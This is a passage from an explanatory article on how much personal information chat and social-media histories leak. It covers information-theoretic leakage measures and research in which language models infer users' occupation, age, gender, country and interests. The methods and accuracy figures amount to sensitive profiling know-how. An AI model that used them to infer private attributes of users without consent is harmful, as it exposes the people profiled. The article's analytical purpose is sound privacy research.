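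Clarkson, Myers and Schneider argue in *Belief in Information Flow* that entropy is therefore the wrong measure whenever a listener's starting belief might be mistaken. In their example, an attacker is 98% sure that a password is A and gives B and C 1% each. The attacker tries A and fails. The entropy of the attacker's belief rises from 0.16 bits to 1 bit, so measured by entropy, the leak is negative. But the attacker has learned a lot, because the probability they give the real password, C, has risen from 1% to 50%. Clarkson and colleagues instead measure the belief's distance from the truth, as in the last column above, by which the attacker gains 5.64 bits.

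Their measure requires knowing the right answer. A researcher with labelled data knows it, but a listener in the middle of a conversation doesn't and can only calculate the entropy.

### How much each message adds

The average fall in entropy from a message is the mutual information between the message and the attribute. For the first message in the nurse example, it is 0.141 − 0.136, or about 0.005 bits. Over a whole conversation, the chain rule splits the total into one term per message. Write A for the attribute, M₁ to Mₙ for the messages, I for mutual information and H for entropy:

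I(A; M₁, …, Mₙ) = I(A; M₁) + I(A; M₂ | M₁) + … + I(A; Mₙ | M₁, …, Mₙ₋₁) ≤ H(A)

Each term is the information a message adds about the attribute for a listener who has already read the earlier messages. The total cannot exceed the attribute's entropy, which is the listener's uncertainty before the first message.

*The Asymptotic Behaviour of Information Leakage Metrics* (Taylor, Vippathalla and Coon, 2024) describes a survey in which half of the participants have a criminal record. To protect them, the publisher flips each yes-or-no answer with probability 1/6 before releasing it. The attribute has 1 bit of entropy, and one released answer reveals 0.35 bits on average. A second, independently randomized release of the same person's answer adds only 0.20 bits, because it partly repeats the first.

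A second release helps the reader on average, but for a particular participant it can undo the first. A reader who sees "no" in the first release is 5/6 sure that the person has no record, and a "yes" in the second returns that belief to the 50% it started at.

A later message can also reveal more when combined with an earlier one than it would alone. Suppose someone writes "I always work the opposite shift to my sister" and, a week later, "my sister's on days this month". If day and night shifts are equally common, neither message alone reveals when the speaker works, but together they show that the speaker is working nights this month. A reader who scored each message separately and added the scores would find no leakage.

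The cap can also hide large leaks about a few people. If one speaker in 50 is a nurse, "nurse or not" has only 0.14 bits of entropy, so average leakage about it can never exceed 0.14 bits per speaker. That average combines the 5.64 bits there are to learn about the nurse with 0.03 bits about each of the other 49 people. A company could expose every nurse among its users and still truthfully report an average of 0.14 bits.

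### Bits or correct guesses

The computer scientist Geoffrey Smith made a different objection to mutual information in 2009, and Aarhus University's *Quantitative security* (2025), a set of lecture slides, reproduces his argument. Smith was concerned with an attacker who gets one guess at a secret. He proposed measuring leakage by how much the message multiplies the chance that this guess is right:

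min-entropy leakage = log₂ (chance of a correct guess after the message / chance before it)

He used two small programs to show how badly this can disagree with mutual information, also called Shannon leakage. *Quantitative Security Analysis for Multi-threaded Programs* (2013) works through them for a secret 64-digit binary number. One program publishes the whole number if it is divisible by eight, and otherwise publishes "1". The other always publishes the last nine binary digits.

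| Program | Shannon leakage | Min-entropy leakage | Chance of guessing the secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishes everything one time in eight | 8.2 bits | 61 bits | just over 1 in 8 |
| Always publishes nine digits | 9 bits | 9 bits | 1 in 2⁵⁵ |

The second program has slightly higher Shannon leakage, but anyone who had to trust one of the two with a password would choose the second.

*Privacy engineering through obfuscation* (2023) points out that min-entropy leakage also has a limitation, because it tracks only the most likely value and ignores what a message reveals about the others. In the nurse example, three messages can multiply the odds by at most 27, which raises the belief from 2% to 36%. The best guess is still "not a nurse", so the min-entropy leakage of the first three messages is zero, whatever they are about. Yet the increase matters to an advertiser who pays extra to reach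 people with a one-in-three chance of being nurses. A later generalisation, g-leakage, can account for this by letting the researcher specify what each guess is worth to the listener, but it requires knowing what the listener wants.

Smith's measure also gives almost the same score to his first program and to one that always reveals all but the last three binary digits of the secret. The first program completely exposes one secret in eight and reveals very little about the rest, while the second narrows every secret to eight candidates. Which is worse for people depends on whether narrowing a secret that far does them any harm.

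Experiments on attribute inference mostly count correct guesses, so their measures are closer to Smith's than to Shannon's. Huang and colleagues also count correct guesses, but they report a difference, whereas Smith uses a ratio.

### Why some beliefs stay vague

The simplest reason a belief stays vague is that the conversation has little to do with the attribute. Someone who only asks for help with spreadsheets will produce likelihood ratios close to 1. Even a modest loss of contrast slows the listener a lot. If nurses' habits lay halfway between those in the table and everyone else's, the divergence would fall from 0.185 to 0.052 nats, and reaching 95% would take about 132 messages instead of 37.

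Two values of an attribute may also produce the same messages. If nurses and veterinary nurses wrote identically, a listener could not tell them apart however many messages they read, a limit that Taylor and colleagues note for any measure of leakage. The listener would rule out every other job, but the odds between these two would stay at their prior ratio. With ten nurses to every veterinary nurse, the belief would stop at 91% nurse and 9% veterinary nurse.

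Rare values take more messages to infer because the belief in them starts lower. In the example, 21 of the 37 messages go to raising the belief from 2% to 50%. Rarity still gives limited protection, because the number of messages needed grows only with the logarithm of the rarity. An occupation ten times rarer needs only about 12 more messages, if its members are just as distinctive in what they write. For an occupation held by one person in 10,000, the average is 66 messages.

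A belief also sharpens more slowly when clues repeat. Twenty messages about the same new rota provide hardly more evidence than one, so counting messages can make a log look more informative than it is.

Some attributes change while the listener is still collecting evidence. Suppose a person is either looking for a new job or not, and has a 5% chance of switching between one message and the next. Even a listener who was certain after the last message can be only 95% sure just before the next one, however long the log gets.

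Speakers can also hide things on purpose. A nurse who mentioned work and health exactly as often as other people do would give the listener no evidence. Avoiding both topics entirely can backfire if all nurses do it. Every message from a nurse would then have the label "other", as 85% of other people's messages do. A listener who knew about this habit would multiply the odds that the speaker is a nurse by 1/0.85 with each message. That is 0.163 nats per message, almost as much as from a nurse who talks freely, and the belief would reach 95% after about 42 messages. A listener who didn't know about the habit would lower the belief with every message. In practice, some nurses hide their work and others don't, and other people avoid these topics too, so silence is usually much weaker evidence than this.

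### Confident and wrong

Bad luck alone can make a listener sure of the wrong answer. Clarkson and colleagues consider a clue that points to the right one of two answers 99 times in 100. A listener who starts at 50% and gets a misleading clue becomes 99% sure of the wrong answer. The entropy of the listener's belief drops by 0.92 bits, while its distance from the truth grows by 5.64 bits.

When a guess is wrong because the first few messages were unrepresentative, more messages usually correct it. Volkova and colleagues classified 100 Twitter users as Democrats or Republicans. With five tweets per user, the misclassified Republicans had scores close to 0, meaning the classifier rated them as clear Democrats. With 100 tweets per user, it made fewer mistakes, and many of those had scores near 0.5, meaning it was uncertain.

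Counting the same evidence twice is a harder mistake to correct. The worked example treated its three health messages as separate clues. But if all three belong to one thread about the speaker's sick father, the speaker would have returned to the subject after first raising it whether or not they were a nurse, so the second and third messages have likelihood ratios close to 1. Counting the thread as a single health message lowers the final belief from 81% to 41%. If the father's illness fully explains the thread, even the first message is no evidence of a job in health care, and the belief falls to 22%.

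The chain rule gives the correct method, which is to estimate how likely each message is given the attribute *and* the earlier messages. This is hard to do well. A listener can make a crude correction by giving less weight to a message that continues an existing thread, but has to guess how much less. Making no correction is itself an extreme guess, because it assumes that people never return to a subject.

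A wrong model of how people talk can be worse still, because more messages then make the listener more confident in the error. Taylor and colleagues prove that, as messages accumulate, belief concentrates on the value whose predicted frequencies are closest to those in the log, measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence. They assume that the true value is on the list with the right frequencies, so it will normally be the closest. If it is missing or badly described, then by the same algebra belief concentrates on the closest of the remaining values.

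Suppose the speaker is a hospital receptionist. Receptionists write about health in 25% of their messages, as nurses do, but about shift work in only 8%. The listener's table has two rows, "nurse" and "everyone else", and the second describes the average non-nurse. The receptionist's messages resemble the first row more closely (a divergence of 0.024 nats, against 0.107), so each message adds an average of 0.084 nats of evidence for "nurse". The listener's belief that the receptionist is a nurse reaches 95% after about 82 messages and around 99.98% after 150.

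The listener could not detect this mistake from the entropy. Checking the counts directly would help, because a nurse should have mentioned shift work about 22 times in 150 messages, and the receptionist has mentioned it only about 12 times. Bayes' rule alone does not include this check, since it only determines which row fits better, even if both fit badly. A model that infers that a woman is a man because she asks about programming has the same problem, and each further question about programming will raise the probability it assigns to that error.

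### From attributes to a name

A listener who knows enough attributes may be able to work out who the speaker is. Singling out one person among about eight billion takes about 33 bits, since log₂ of eight billion is 32.9. An attribute shared by a fraction p of people provides log₂(1/p) bits.

| Attribute | Share of people | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Lives in a particular town of 50,000 | 1 in 160,000 | 17.3 |
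| Birthday | 1 in 365 | 8.5 |
| Year of birth | about 1 in 70 | 6.1 |
| Gender | about 1 in 2 | 1.0 |
| Total | | 32.9 |

With 33 bits of information, the description fits about one person on average. If the speaker fits it, the chance that nobody else does is only about 38%. One more independent attribute, shared by one person in 50, raises that chance to 98%, so reliable identification takes several bits more than 33.

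Few listeners have to consider everyone in the world, though. An employer reading an anonymous complaint from one of 500 employees needs about 9 bits of information to narrow them down to one expected match.

Adding up the bits from each attribute is correct only if the attributes are independent. Suppose that 90% of nurses are women. Gender alone is worth 1 bit, but once the listener knows that the speaker is a nurse, learning the gender adds only 0.47 bits on average. Correlated attributes together reveal less, on average, than the sum of their separate values. But the amount varies by person. Gender adds just 0.15 bits for a female nurse and 3.3 for a male nurse, so people with unusual combinations of attributes are easier to find than the separate figures suggest.

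Writing style can identify people without revealing any of these attributes. Almishari, Kaafar and colleagues (2014), in *Are 140 Characters Enough?*, took tweets from 2009, treated up to 100 from each author as anonymous, and tried to match them to that author's remaining tweets. They used a naive Bayes classifier, which multiplies likelihoods as if every clue were independent. The only clues were the frequencies of the 676 possible letter pairs.

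Using letter pairs in 100 anonymous tweets, the program correctly identified 95% of 8,262 very active users and 87% of 10,000 less active ones with its first choice. Picking one author out of 8,262 takes 13 bits of information. With single letters instead of pairs, the program still identified 74% of the very active users. With letter pairs from only five tweets, it ranked the right author among its top ten candidates about two-thirds of the time for that group.

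Letter pairs are far from independent, so the program's probabilities would have been much too close to 0 or 1. That matters less here than in the nurse example, because a match only requires ranking the right author first, and double counting can inflate all the scores without changing their order.

The test was easier than most real searches because Almishari and colleagues split each person's tweets at random, so the two halves came from the same months and probably shared subjects and even conversations. They partly addressed this by finding 14 people who openly ran two accounts, often on different subjects, and mixing them in with the thousands of others. With more than 20 tweets from one account, the program matched all 14 people to their other account. Every search also needed a large sample of the author's writing for comparison, and few people had written that much. Of the more than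 15 million accounts in the full collection, 1.4% had at least 300 tweets in those months, and 73% had ten or fewer.

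## How language models turn a history into a guess

Almishari and colleagues could treat all 676 letter pairs the same way because everyone's writing is full of them. Clues to an occupation are much rarer. A nurse may send fifty messages about television and dinner for each one that mentions a ward, so a program that reads the whole history has to find the few useful messages before it can combine them.

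A crude program skips that search, guesses a job from each message separately, and takes the most common guess. The message about the ward then gets one vote against fifty from the other messages. The program also learns badly because its training examples include many remarks about dinner labeled "nurse".

### Weighting the words that matter

Tigunova and colleagues designed their 2019 neural networks, which they called Hidden Attribute Models, to learn which words and messages to concentrate on. The version that is easiest to follow has four steps:

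1. It represents each word as a list of 300 numbers, with similar lists for words that people use in similar ways.
2. It averages the words in a message to get one list for the message.
3. It averages the messages to get one list for the speaker.
4. It converts the speaker's list into a probability for each possible value, such as each of 43 professions.

Both averages are weighted. The network computes a relevance score w for each word or message, then turns the scores into weights:

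αᵢ = exp(wᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(wⱼ)

This technique is called attention. For one soldier in a film script, the network gave high weights to *mission*, *guard*, *barracks* and *colonel*, and low weights to the rest of the dialogue.

The table compares three methods on film characters. The profession and age scores are mean reciprocal ranks, which means each is one divided by the position of the right answer in the program's ranking, averaged over characters. A program that always ranked the right answer second would score 0.5.

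| Method | Profession | Age group | Gender (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding every explicit statement, otherwise guessing | 0.21 | 0.41 | 67% |
| Labelling each message and taking the majority | 0.19 | 0.66 | 60% |
| Hidden Attribute Model with weighted messages | 0.43 | 0.73 | 77% |

The first row is the highest score a program could get by only looking for disclosure, so the gap between it and the last row comes from inference. A simpler neural network scored slightly higher on profession, at 0.47, but mainly by doing well on common jobs. When every profession counted equally, it scored 0.20, compared with 0.50 for the Hidden Attribute Model.

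The network also learned some misleading associations. The words it associated most strongly with waiters included *stalkers*, *murdered* and *overheard*, apparently because of one waiter's part in one film. Networks trained on Reddit posts and tested on film characters scored only about 0.2 on profession.

Because the weights add up to 1, the network would give a speaker the same probabilities if they sent every message twice. It therefore has the same strength and weakness as Van Durme's running average.

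### From trained programs to prompts

A Hidden Attribute Model can connect barracks with soldiers only if its training data linked them. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2021) tried to add more general knowledge in *Extracting and Inferring Personal Attributes from Dialogue*, working with one sentence at a time. They separated extraction, where the answer appears in the sentence ("I work as a receptionist"), from inference, where it doesn't. For example, a speaker "in the 99th height percentile" is tall, and one who dreams of "calling a ball game" wants to be an umpire.

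Their system used a small language model, GPT-2, to propose ten answers and a second model to choose among them. Its F1 score was 59.2 out of 100 on extraction and 39.2 on inference. F1 combines the share of a program's answers that are right with the share of the right answers it finds. Without the second model, the inference score fell to 25.9, because GPT-2 often had the right answer in its list but ranked it too low. The system could not combine clues from different sentences, so it would have missed the nurse in the evening chat.

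Larger models made it possible to do both jobs with a prompt. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) gave general-purpose language models text from real Reddit profiles and asked for attributes such as location, income and sex, without training them for the task. The best accuracy was 85% for a single guess and 95% when any of three guesses could be right. Researchers have since kept the basic idea and worked on its practical problems. Some histories are too long to read at once, new messages keep arriving, and a guess alone doesn't show which messages led to it.

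### Three ways to read a long history

Current designs differ mostly in what they store between the messages and the guess.

| Design | What it keeps | What it can lose | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pass over the full text | Every message, word for word | Anything beyond the model's length limit | Rereading the history for each update |
| Running summary | A short profile, revised after each batch of messages | Details left out of the profile, and the source of each conclusion | One model call per batch |
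| Source-linked graph | Extracted facts and relationships, with links to the messages | Clues missed during extraction or search | Processing every message at the start, then a search for each attribute |

Khan, He and colleagues (2026) developed the graph design in *GraphProfiler*. Their program saves each post as a separate file. A language model extracts the things a post mentions, such as places, habits or money worries, and the relationships between them, while the program records which file each item came from. To infer income, the program searches the graph for items about work, lifestyle and finances. The model then guesses the person's income and cites the items that support the guess, and the program looks up the posts those items came from. The program can add new posts to the graph without having the model reread the old ones.

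In one example from Khan and colleagues, scattered remarks about budgeting, part-time work and studying led to a guess of low income. When the researchers deleted the cited posts and rebuilt the graph, the guess changed to medium. Deleting the same number of randomly chosen posts left it at low.

The researchers compared GraphProfiler with a single pass in the style of Staab and colleagues and with AutoProfiler, which breaks the work into several steps for AI agents. All three used GPT-4o. On synthetic histories with eight attributes, they were almost equally accurate, at 86.7% for GraphProfiler, 88.7% for the single pass and 88.3% for AutoProfiler. The differences were larger when the programs had to infer age and sex from 93,591 comments by 208 real Reddit users. The researchers had removed comments they detected as stating either one.

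| Design | Attributes with an answer | Correct, counting missing answers as wrong | Correct for the 143 users all three completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single pass | 96.6% | 92.1% | 94.8% |
| AutoProfiler | 69.2% | 57.0% | 82.2% |
| GraphProfiler | 100% | 84.6% | 85.3% |

The single pass clearly did better than the graph, even though it failed on seven users whose histories exceeded GPT-4o's limit. It would probably have failed more often if the researchers had not excluded everyone with 2,500 or more comments. The graph isn't worth the trouble for someone who only wants the best guess about a person with a moderately long history.

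The method's advantage is that it cites posts as evidence for its guesses. The typical guess about a Reddit user cited around 3% of their posts. Given only the cited posts, a language model recovered the attribute 52% of the time, compared with 7.5% for an equal number of random posts. The cited posts matter, but about half the time they aren't enough by themselves.

The posts a program cites as evidence for a guess often aren't necessary to make it. Khan and colleagues took 30 Reddit users whose attributes the program had inferred correctly and deleted all the cited posts. The program still got 73% of the attributes right, compared with 88% after random deletions. A long history usually contains other clues to the same fact, so the cited posts may be only one of several sets of evidence that support the answer.

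### The cost of admitting ignorance

None of these tests rewards a program for recognising that there is too little evidence. Hidden Attribute Models had no "cannot tell" option, since every person in the data had exactly one label for each attribute. GraphProfiler rates the evidence for each guess as grounded, weak, implicit or none, but the rating doesn't affect its score, and a missing answer counts as a mistake.

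Counting unanswered cases as wrong encourages guessing. Suppose one program states the sex of 60 people out of 100 and gets 57 right. Another gives the same 60 answers and tosses a coin for the other 40. On average, the second scores 77% and the first 57%, although the second's extra correct answers come from chance. Scoring only the attempted answers would put the first program ahead, 95% to 77%, but a program could then look good by answering only the easy cases. A fair report needs both the share of people for whom a program answers and its accuracy on those people.

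Loose matching also raises the scores. Khan and colleagues count a guess as correct if it gives an age range that includes the true age, or if it names the right country when the label is a city. Those rules are sensible for measuring whether something has leaked, but "somewhere in Australia" exposes a person much less than "Hobart" does.

### Old interests in a running summary

A running summary suits a listener who can't keep rereading everything, such as an assistant with persistent memory. *StreamProfileBench* (Wang, Duan and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 14 language models maintain one, using more than 120,000 posts by 7,451 users of five Chinese social media platforms over 30 days.

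At each step, a model received its previous profile of a user and a new batch of posts. It updated the profile, then picked from a list the topics it predicted the user would tag or otherwise mark in the next batch. A quarter of the listed topics were correct. The wrong ones included trending topics, topics similar to the user's own, random topics and past interests that didn't come up in the next batch. The model had to pick exactly as many topics as there were correct answers, so this test had no "cannot tell" option either.

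The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, found 52% of the correct topics. Llama 3.1 8B found 25%, hardly better than the 24% expected from random picks. The next table shows where several models went wrong.

| Model | Continuing interests found | New interests found | Faded interests wrongly picked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 46% | 48% |
| GPT-5.1 | 71% | 31% | 63% |
| GPT-5 mini | 82% | 23% | 72% |
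| Llama 3.1 8B | 71% | 12% | 72% |

All 14 models were better at finding continuing interests than new ones. They wrongly picked trending, similar and random topics less than 10% of the time each. Their main weakness was that they still picked interests that had faded.

Part of the difficulty is that people seldom announce a loss of interest. Someone who gives up badminton just stops posting about it, and the listener has to notice the absence. The benchmark's definition of fading is also harsh, because someone who posts about badminton every other week can be counted as having lost interest in the weeks between. Wang, Duan and colleagues may therefore count some guesses as outdated when it was reasonable to keep assuming the interest, and a month of posts is too little evidence to tell which guesses those are.

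Reading all the posts at once worked no better than keeping a running summary. DeepSeek V3.2 found 44% of the correct topics with a running summary and 39% with the full text, while Gemini 3 Flash found about 50% with either method. Updating the summary more often, with fewer posts each time, raised the scores to 48% and 53% but required more model calls. Gemini also did about as well without its earlier summaries, so most of its answers were coming from the latest posts.

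### Do language models follow Bayes' rule?

Revising a summary after each batch resembles using a posterior as the next prior. To check whether a language model updates correctly, researchers need a task simple enough that they can calculate the right answer. *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) uses flight bookings. A simulated user has hidden preferences about departure time, duration, stops and price, with 624 possible combinations. In each of five rounds, an assistant recommends one of three flights and then learns which one the user chose. After every round, the researchers also tested the assistant on 100 new sets of flights.

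Researchers compared language models with a program that starts with equal probabilities for all 624 combinations and applies Bayes' rule exactly. Random recommendations would be right a third of the time.

| Assistant | After one round | After five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 37% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 40% | 42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 51% |
| Llama 3 70B | 45% | 58% |
| Human participants, on 48 of the users | 39% | 47% |
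| Exact Bayes | 58% | 81% |

Most of the models learned almost nothing after the first choice. Asking them to reason step by step didn't help much, and neither did extending the task to 30 rounds. These models are now old, and current ones may do better.

When 500 real people played the user, the same models did well from the start but still didn't improve from round to round. *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* (van Steenkiste and Linzen, 2026) describes a typical shortcut of untrained models, which is to assume that everyone wants cheap flights because most people do. In attribute inference too, a listener can be accurate on average by applying a stereotype to everyone, but then a person who doesn't fit it gains nothing by providing more evidence.

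Qiu and colleagues then trained three of the smaller models in two ways, using different sets of sample conversations. In one set, the assistant was an "oracle" that had access to the user's preferences and always recommended the right flight. In the other, the assistant was the exact Bayesian program, which made many mistakes in the early rounds.

| Model | No extra training | Oracle training | Bayesian training |
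|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 61% | 76% |
| Llama 3 8B | 38% | 62% | 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% | 53% | 68% |

These are accuracies after five rounds. The Bayesian program, which made mistakes, was a better teacher than the oracle, which was always right. This is probably because the oracle's first recommendation depends on knowledge that isn't in the conversation, so a model can't learn from it how to weigh evidence. The Bayesian program's wrong guesses were sensible given the evidence it had. The training also carried over to tasks the models hadn't practised. On hotel recommendations, Gemma scored 66% after Bayesian training, 53% after oracle training and 37% with neither.

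Choosing flights and hotels reveals only a model's top choice. *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) recorded the probabilities that seven open models gave after each new piece of evidence. In one task, a model saw up to 50 film ratings and had to identify which of four types of viewer had given them. The researchers hid the film titles, so the model could use only the pattern of ratings. Larger models gave more probability to the right type as the ratings accumulated, but less than the reference, an exact Bayesian calculation. On average, 45% of the largest model's probability would have to move to match the reference, compared with 61% for the smallest. The comparison is slightly unfair because the models saw only each type's average rating per film, while the reference used the full spread of ratings.

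When the models estimated a coin's bias from 100 flips, the smaller ones tended to stay too close to 50%, while the larger ones often moved too far towards 0% or 100%. Some small models also gave different estimates depending on whether they saw the flips one at a time or all together, although a Bayesian would give the same estimate either way.

Better inference also didn't guarantee better prediction. Llama 70B was better than Llama 3B at identifying the type of viewer but worse at matching the Bayesian forecast of how that viewer would rate another film. In a simulated medical conversation, the strongest models gave about 80% probability to the patient's true style of reporting, such as exaggerating symptoms or playing them down, but didn't reliably correct for it when judging how urgent the case was. Studying only a model's replies can therefore miss leakage, because the model may have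 inferred something about a user that its replies don't reflect.

### Keeping the probabilities outside the model

*BED-LLM* (2025) warns that simply giving a language model the conversation often produces beliefs that contradict the user's earlier answers. To avoid such errors, several newer systems keep an explicit list of possibilities and use the model only for the part of the task it does well.

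*Distilling Bayesian Belief States into Language Models for Auditable Negotiation* (2026) infers how a negotiating partner ranks three things, so there are six possible orderings. A language model scores how well the conversation fits each ordering, and a separate module turns the scores into a posterior. Anyone can inspect the posterior, but it can be too confident because the scores are not calibrated likelihoods. For preferences too varied to list in advance, *HyperTrace* (2026) keeps several descriptions of the user in ordinary language. Each time the user makes a choice, it gives more weight to the descriptions that predicted it, drops weak ones, and adds new ones so that it doesn't settle too early.

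A language model can also be trained to imitate such a system. *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (2026) does this with an agent that chooses questions and updates beliefs. On a film recommendation test where zero is the best score, the trained model scored 0.10, compared with 0.16 for the best previously reported language model.

### Reading the model's picture of its user

A language model can also hold information about a user that never appears in its replies. At each layer of the network, the model represents each word or word fragment as a long list of numbers called activations. A linear probe uses a weighted sum of these numbers to predict something, such as whether the user is a child. Researchers choose the weights using conversations where the answer is known, and leave the language model unchanged. If the probe works on new conversations, the activations must contain information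 about the user's age.

In 2024, researchers used such probes to build TalkTuner, a dashboard that shows people a chatbot's internal estimate of their age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, and lets them change it. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds About Their Users… and Know It?* describes a small follow-up project on age, using Llama 3.2 3B and 600 artificial conversations. Some of its probes were 95% accurate at distinguishing children, adolescents, adults and older adults, but the clues were obvious, such as a mention of dinosaurs and candy in one test message and a request for things to do in retirement in another.

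Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, returned to the flight task and the trained versions of Gemma to test whether the model's internal estimate of the user's preferences changes correctly with each turn. Their probes recovered approximate probabilities for these preferences, most clearly from the middle layers. Changes in the activations between rounds also correlated with changes in the exact Bayesian belief, at 0.59 after Bayesian training and 0.53 after oracle training. The original model showed no such pattern.

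Shuffling the earlier rounds made no significant difference to either trained model's recommendations, so both passed one of the tests Good suggested for weighing evidence. The model with Bayesian training chose the same flight as exact Bayes 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the model with oracle training.

A successful probe shows that a model's activations contain information, but doesn't prove that the model uses it. Tsvilodub and colleagues tested this by altering the activations. Inserting a different belief about the user shifted the recommendations partway towards that belief. Transferring beliefs from the Bayesian-trained model to the oracle-trained one improved the oracle-trained model's choices, but not to the Bayesian-trained model's level. The oracle-trained model had useful information about the user that it wasn't fully using.

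### When someone else takes over the keyboard

The Llama project also tested conversations in which the user changes partway through. In each of 96 artificial conversations, two messages came from a user in one age group and the next three from a user in another. In half of them, the first user announced the change, for example a child saying it was bedtime and their mother was taking over. After an announcement, the probe's estimate switched to the new age group almost immediately. Without one, the switch took between zero and two turns on average, depending on the new user's age group.

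The running summaries were slower to change than this, but they were based on very different evidence. A shift from a child's question about a teddy bear to a memo about third-quarter deadlines is hard to overlook, whereas a fading interest produces no message at all. Each conversation also had only two messages before the change. The project's results don't show how quickly the estimate would change after two hundred messages, or with a subtler contrast, such as a 40-year-old taking over from a 60-year-old.

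Asking the model directly was a poor way to find out what its activations contained. When asked for the user's age group, Llama overwhelmingly answered "child", whoever the user was. Its answers improved when the experimenter pushed the activations towards the correct age group, though this partly supplies the answer. An assistant that gives a wrong or vague reply to "how old do you think I am?" may still adjust its other replies to a more accurate estimate.

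### Age prediction in ChatGPT

OpenAI uses this kind of inference to predict users' ages from their conversation topics and account activity. If the system mistakes an adult for a teenager, it applies a teenager's restrictions to their account.

A single accuracy figure would be little help in judging such a system, because its results depend on the share of teenagers it misses, the share of adults it wrongly flags, and the share of users who are teenagers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it flags 90% of teenagers and 5% of adults. If 100 of every 1,000 accounts belong to teenagers, it flags 90 teenagers and 45 adults, so a third of the people it restricts are adults. If only 30 do, it flags 27 teenagers and about 48 adults, so most of the people it restricts are adults.

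OpenAI can wrongly flag fewer adults as teenagers by requiring stronger evidence, but the system will then miss more teenagers. Every account has to run under either the teenage or the adult rules, so OpenAI can't leave out unclear cases as a researcher could. The choice is harder when a family shares an account, because the right set of rules may change from one message to the next.

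## What has been measured in real chat histories

Age was harder to infer than gender or country when Zaman and Garimella tested a language model on real ChatGPT histories. In February 2026 they recruited people through Clickworker, an online piecework site, and paid them to donate everything they had written to ChatGPT. The 1,057 people in the main test lived in India (456), Nigeria (206), Brazil (205) and Pakistan (190). Each had sent more than ten messages and had given their age and country in a survey. Their gender, recorded as male or female, came from Clickworker.

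Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from 2024, first removed messages in which users openly stated demographic facts about themselves. Then it read the first 5% of each person's remaining messages, wrote two or three sentences of reasoning, and guessed the person's country, gender and age bracket. It did the same with the first 10%, the first 15% and so on up to the full history, making about 63,000 guesses in all. It chose gender and age from a list but could name any country.

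### What the scores mean

Zaman and Garimella report their results as F1, which combines precision and recall. For women, precision is the share of users classified as women who were women, and recall is the share of all the women that the model classified correctly.

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

With the full histories, the model classified 237 users as women and was right about 181 of them, a precision of 76%. The users included 360 women, so recall was only 50%. The F1 score was 0.61 for women and 0.84 for men. The weighted F1 for gender, which averages the two scores in proportion to the size of each group, was 0.76.

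| Attribute | Always naming the largest group | Program trained on word and style counts | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.86 |
| Gender | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Age bracket | 0.23 | 0.48 | 0.51 |

Weighted F1 makes the first column look worse than it is. Someone who called every user a man would be right 66% of the time but would score only 0.52, because their F1 for women would be zero. Measured by accuracy, the share of guesses that are correct, the model's lead on gender and age is much smaller. The first column of figures in the next table is calculated from the group sizes.

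| Attribute | Always naming the largest group | First 5% of history | First 25% | Full history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 43% | 59% | 75% | 81% |
| Gender | 66% | 73% | 75% | 76% |
| Age bracket | 40% | 43% | 49% | 52% |

The model beat the simplest guess by 38 percentage points on country, 12 on age and 10 on gender. On age, a much cruder program trained on the same group of people scored almost as well as the model.

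The F1 score of 0.86 for country slightly overstates the model's accuracy, since only 81% of its guesses are right. The gap can arise because a wrong guess outside the four countries, such as placing a Nigerian in the United States, lowers recall for Nigeria but doesn't lower precision for any of the four. Language also explains part of the result, since Portuguese points strongly to Brazil. If all the Brazilians wrote in Portuguese, a program that recognised Portuguese and guessed India for everyone else would score about 0.49, close to the trained program's 0.52. Llama's gain from about 0.5 to 0.86 came mainly from telling Indians, Nigerians and Pakistanis apart.

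Newer models might do better. In a preliminary check on 100 guesses per attribute, Llama 3.3 70B beat the next-best open model by five or six percentage points on each, and the smallest model did worst. But Zaman and Garimella point out that commercial models might do worse, by refusing to guess.

### When a guess becomes right and stays right

Zaman and Garimella measure how quickly an attribute leaks by finding the smallest share of a chat history at which the model's guess is right and remains right at every later step. The median share was 5% for country, 5% for gender and 70% for age. Since 5% was the first step, the true medians for country and gender could be lower.

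These medians exclude everyone the model got wrong at the end, because it never settled on a correct guess for them. For age, that leaves out 48% of users. The median was 70%, so after reading 70% of each user's messages, the model had settled on the right bracket for only about a quarter of all users. The median for women was 20%, but this excludes half of the women.

The number of messages in 5% of a history also depends on the history's length. The donors had sent roughly 1,000 messages each on average, so 5% would be about 50, but it is one message for someone who sent 20 and 250 for someone who sent 5,000. Fifty messages is a lot of evidence, since about 37 average messages were enough to raise a belief from 2% to 95% in the invented nurse example. A finding that gender leaks "within the first 5%" could therefore mean that it leaks in a single message or over months.

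The problem is more serious for gender, because a program that always answered "male" without reading anything would be right about every man in the study from the 5% step onward, so its median would also be 5%. Llama's results partly resemble that program's. It had correctly classified 90% of the men and 46% of the women after a quarter of the history, and the figures were 89% and 50% after the full history. Its overall accuracy on gender rose by only 3 points between the first 5% of the history and the whole.

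With the full histories, the model answered "male" for 89% of the men but also for 46% of the women, a likelihood ratio of just under 2, so that answer is weak evidence that someone is a man. It answered "female" for 50% of the women and 8% of the men, a ratio of about 6.3. Among equal numbers of men and women, "male" would be right 66% of the time and "female" 86%. A correct early guess is therefore much better evidence that the messages revealed something when the person is a woman.

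Researchers could separate the model's default guess from what it infers from the messages by having it guess before reading any, then counting only the improvement. Huang and colleagues make a similar comparison between replies written with and without the sensitive records. The problem is smaller for country, because the model usually defaulted to the United States, where nobody in the study lived. A correct country guess had to come from something in the messages, and accuracy kept rising well after the first 5%.

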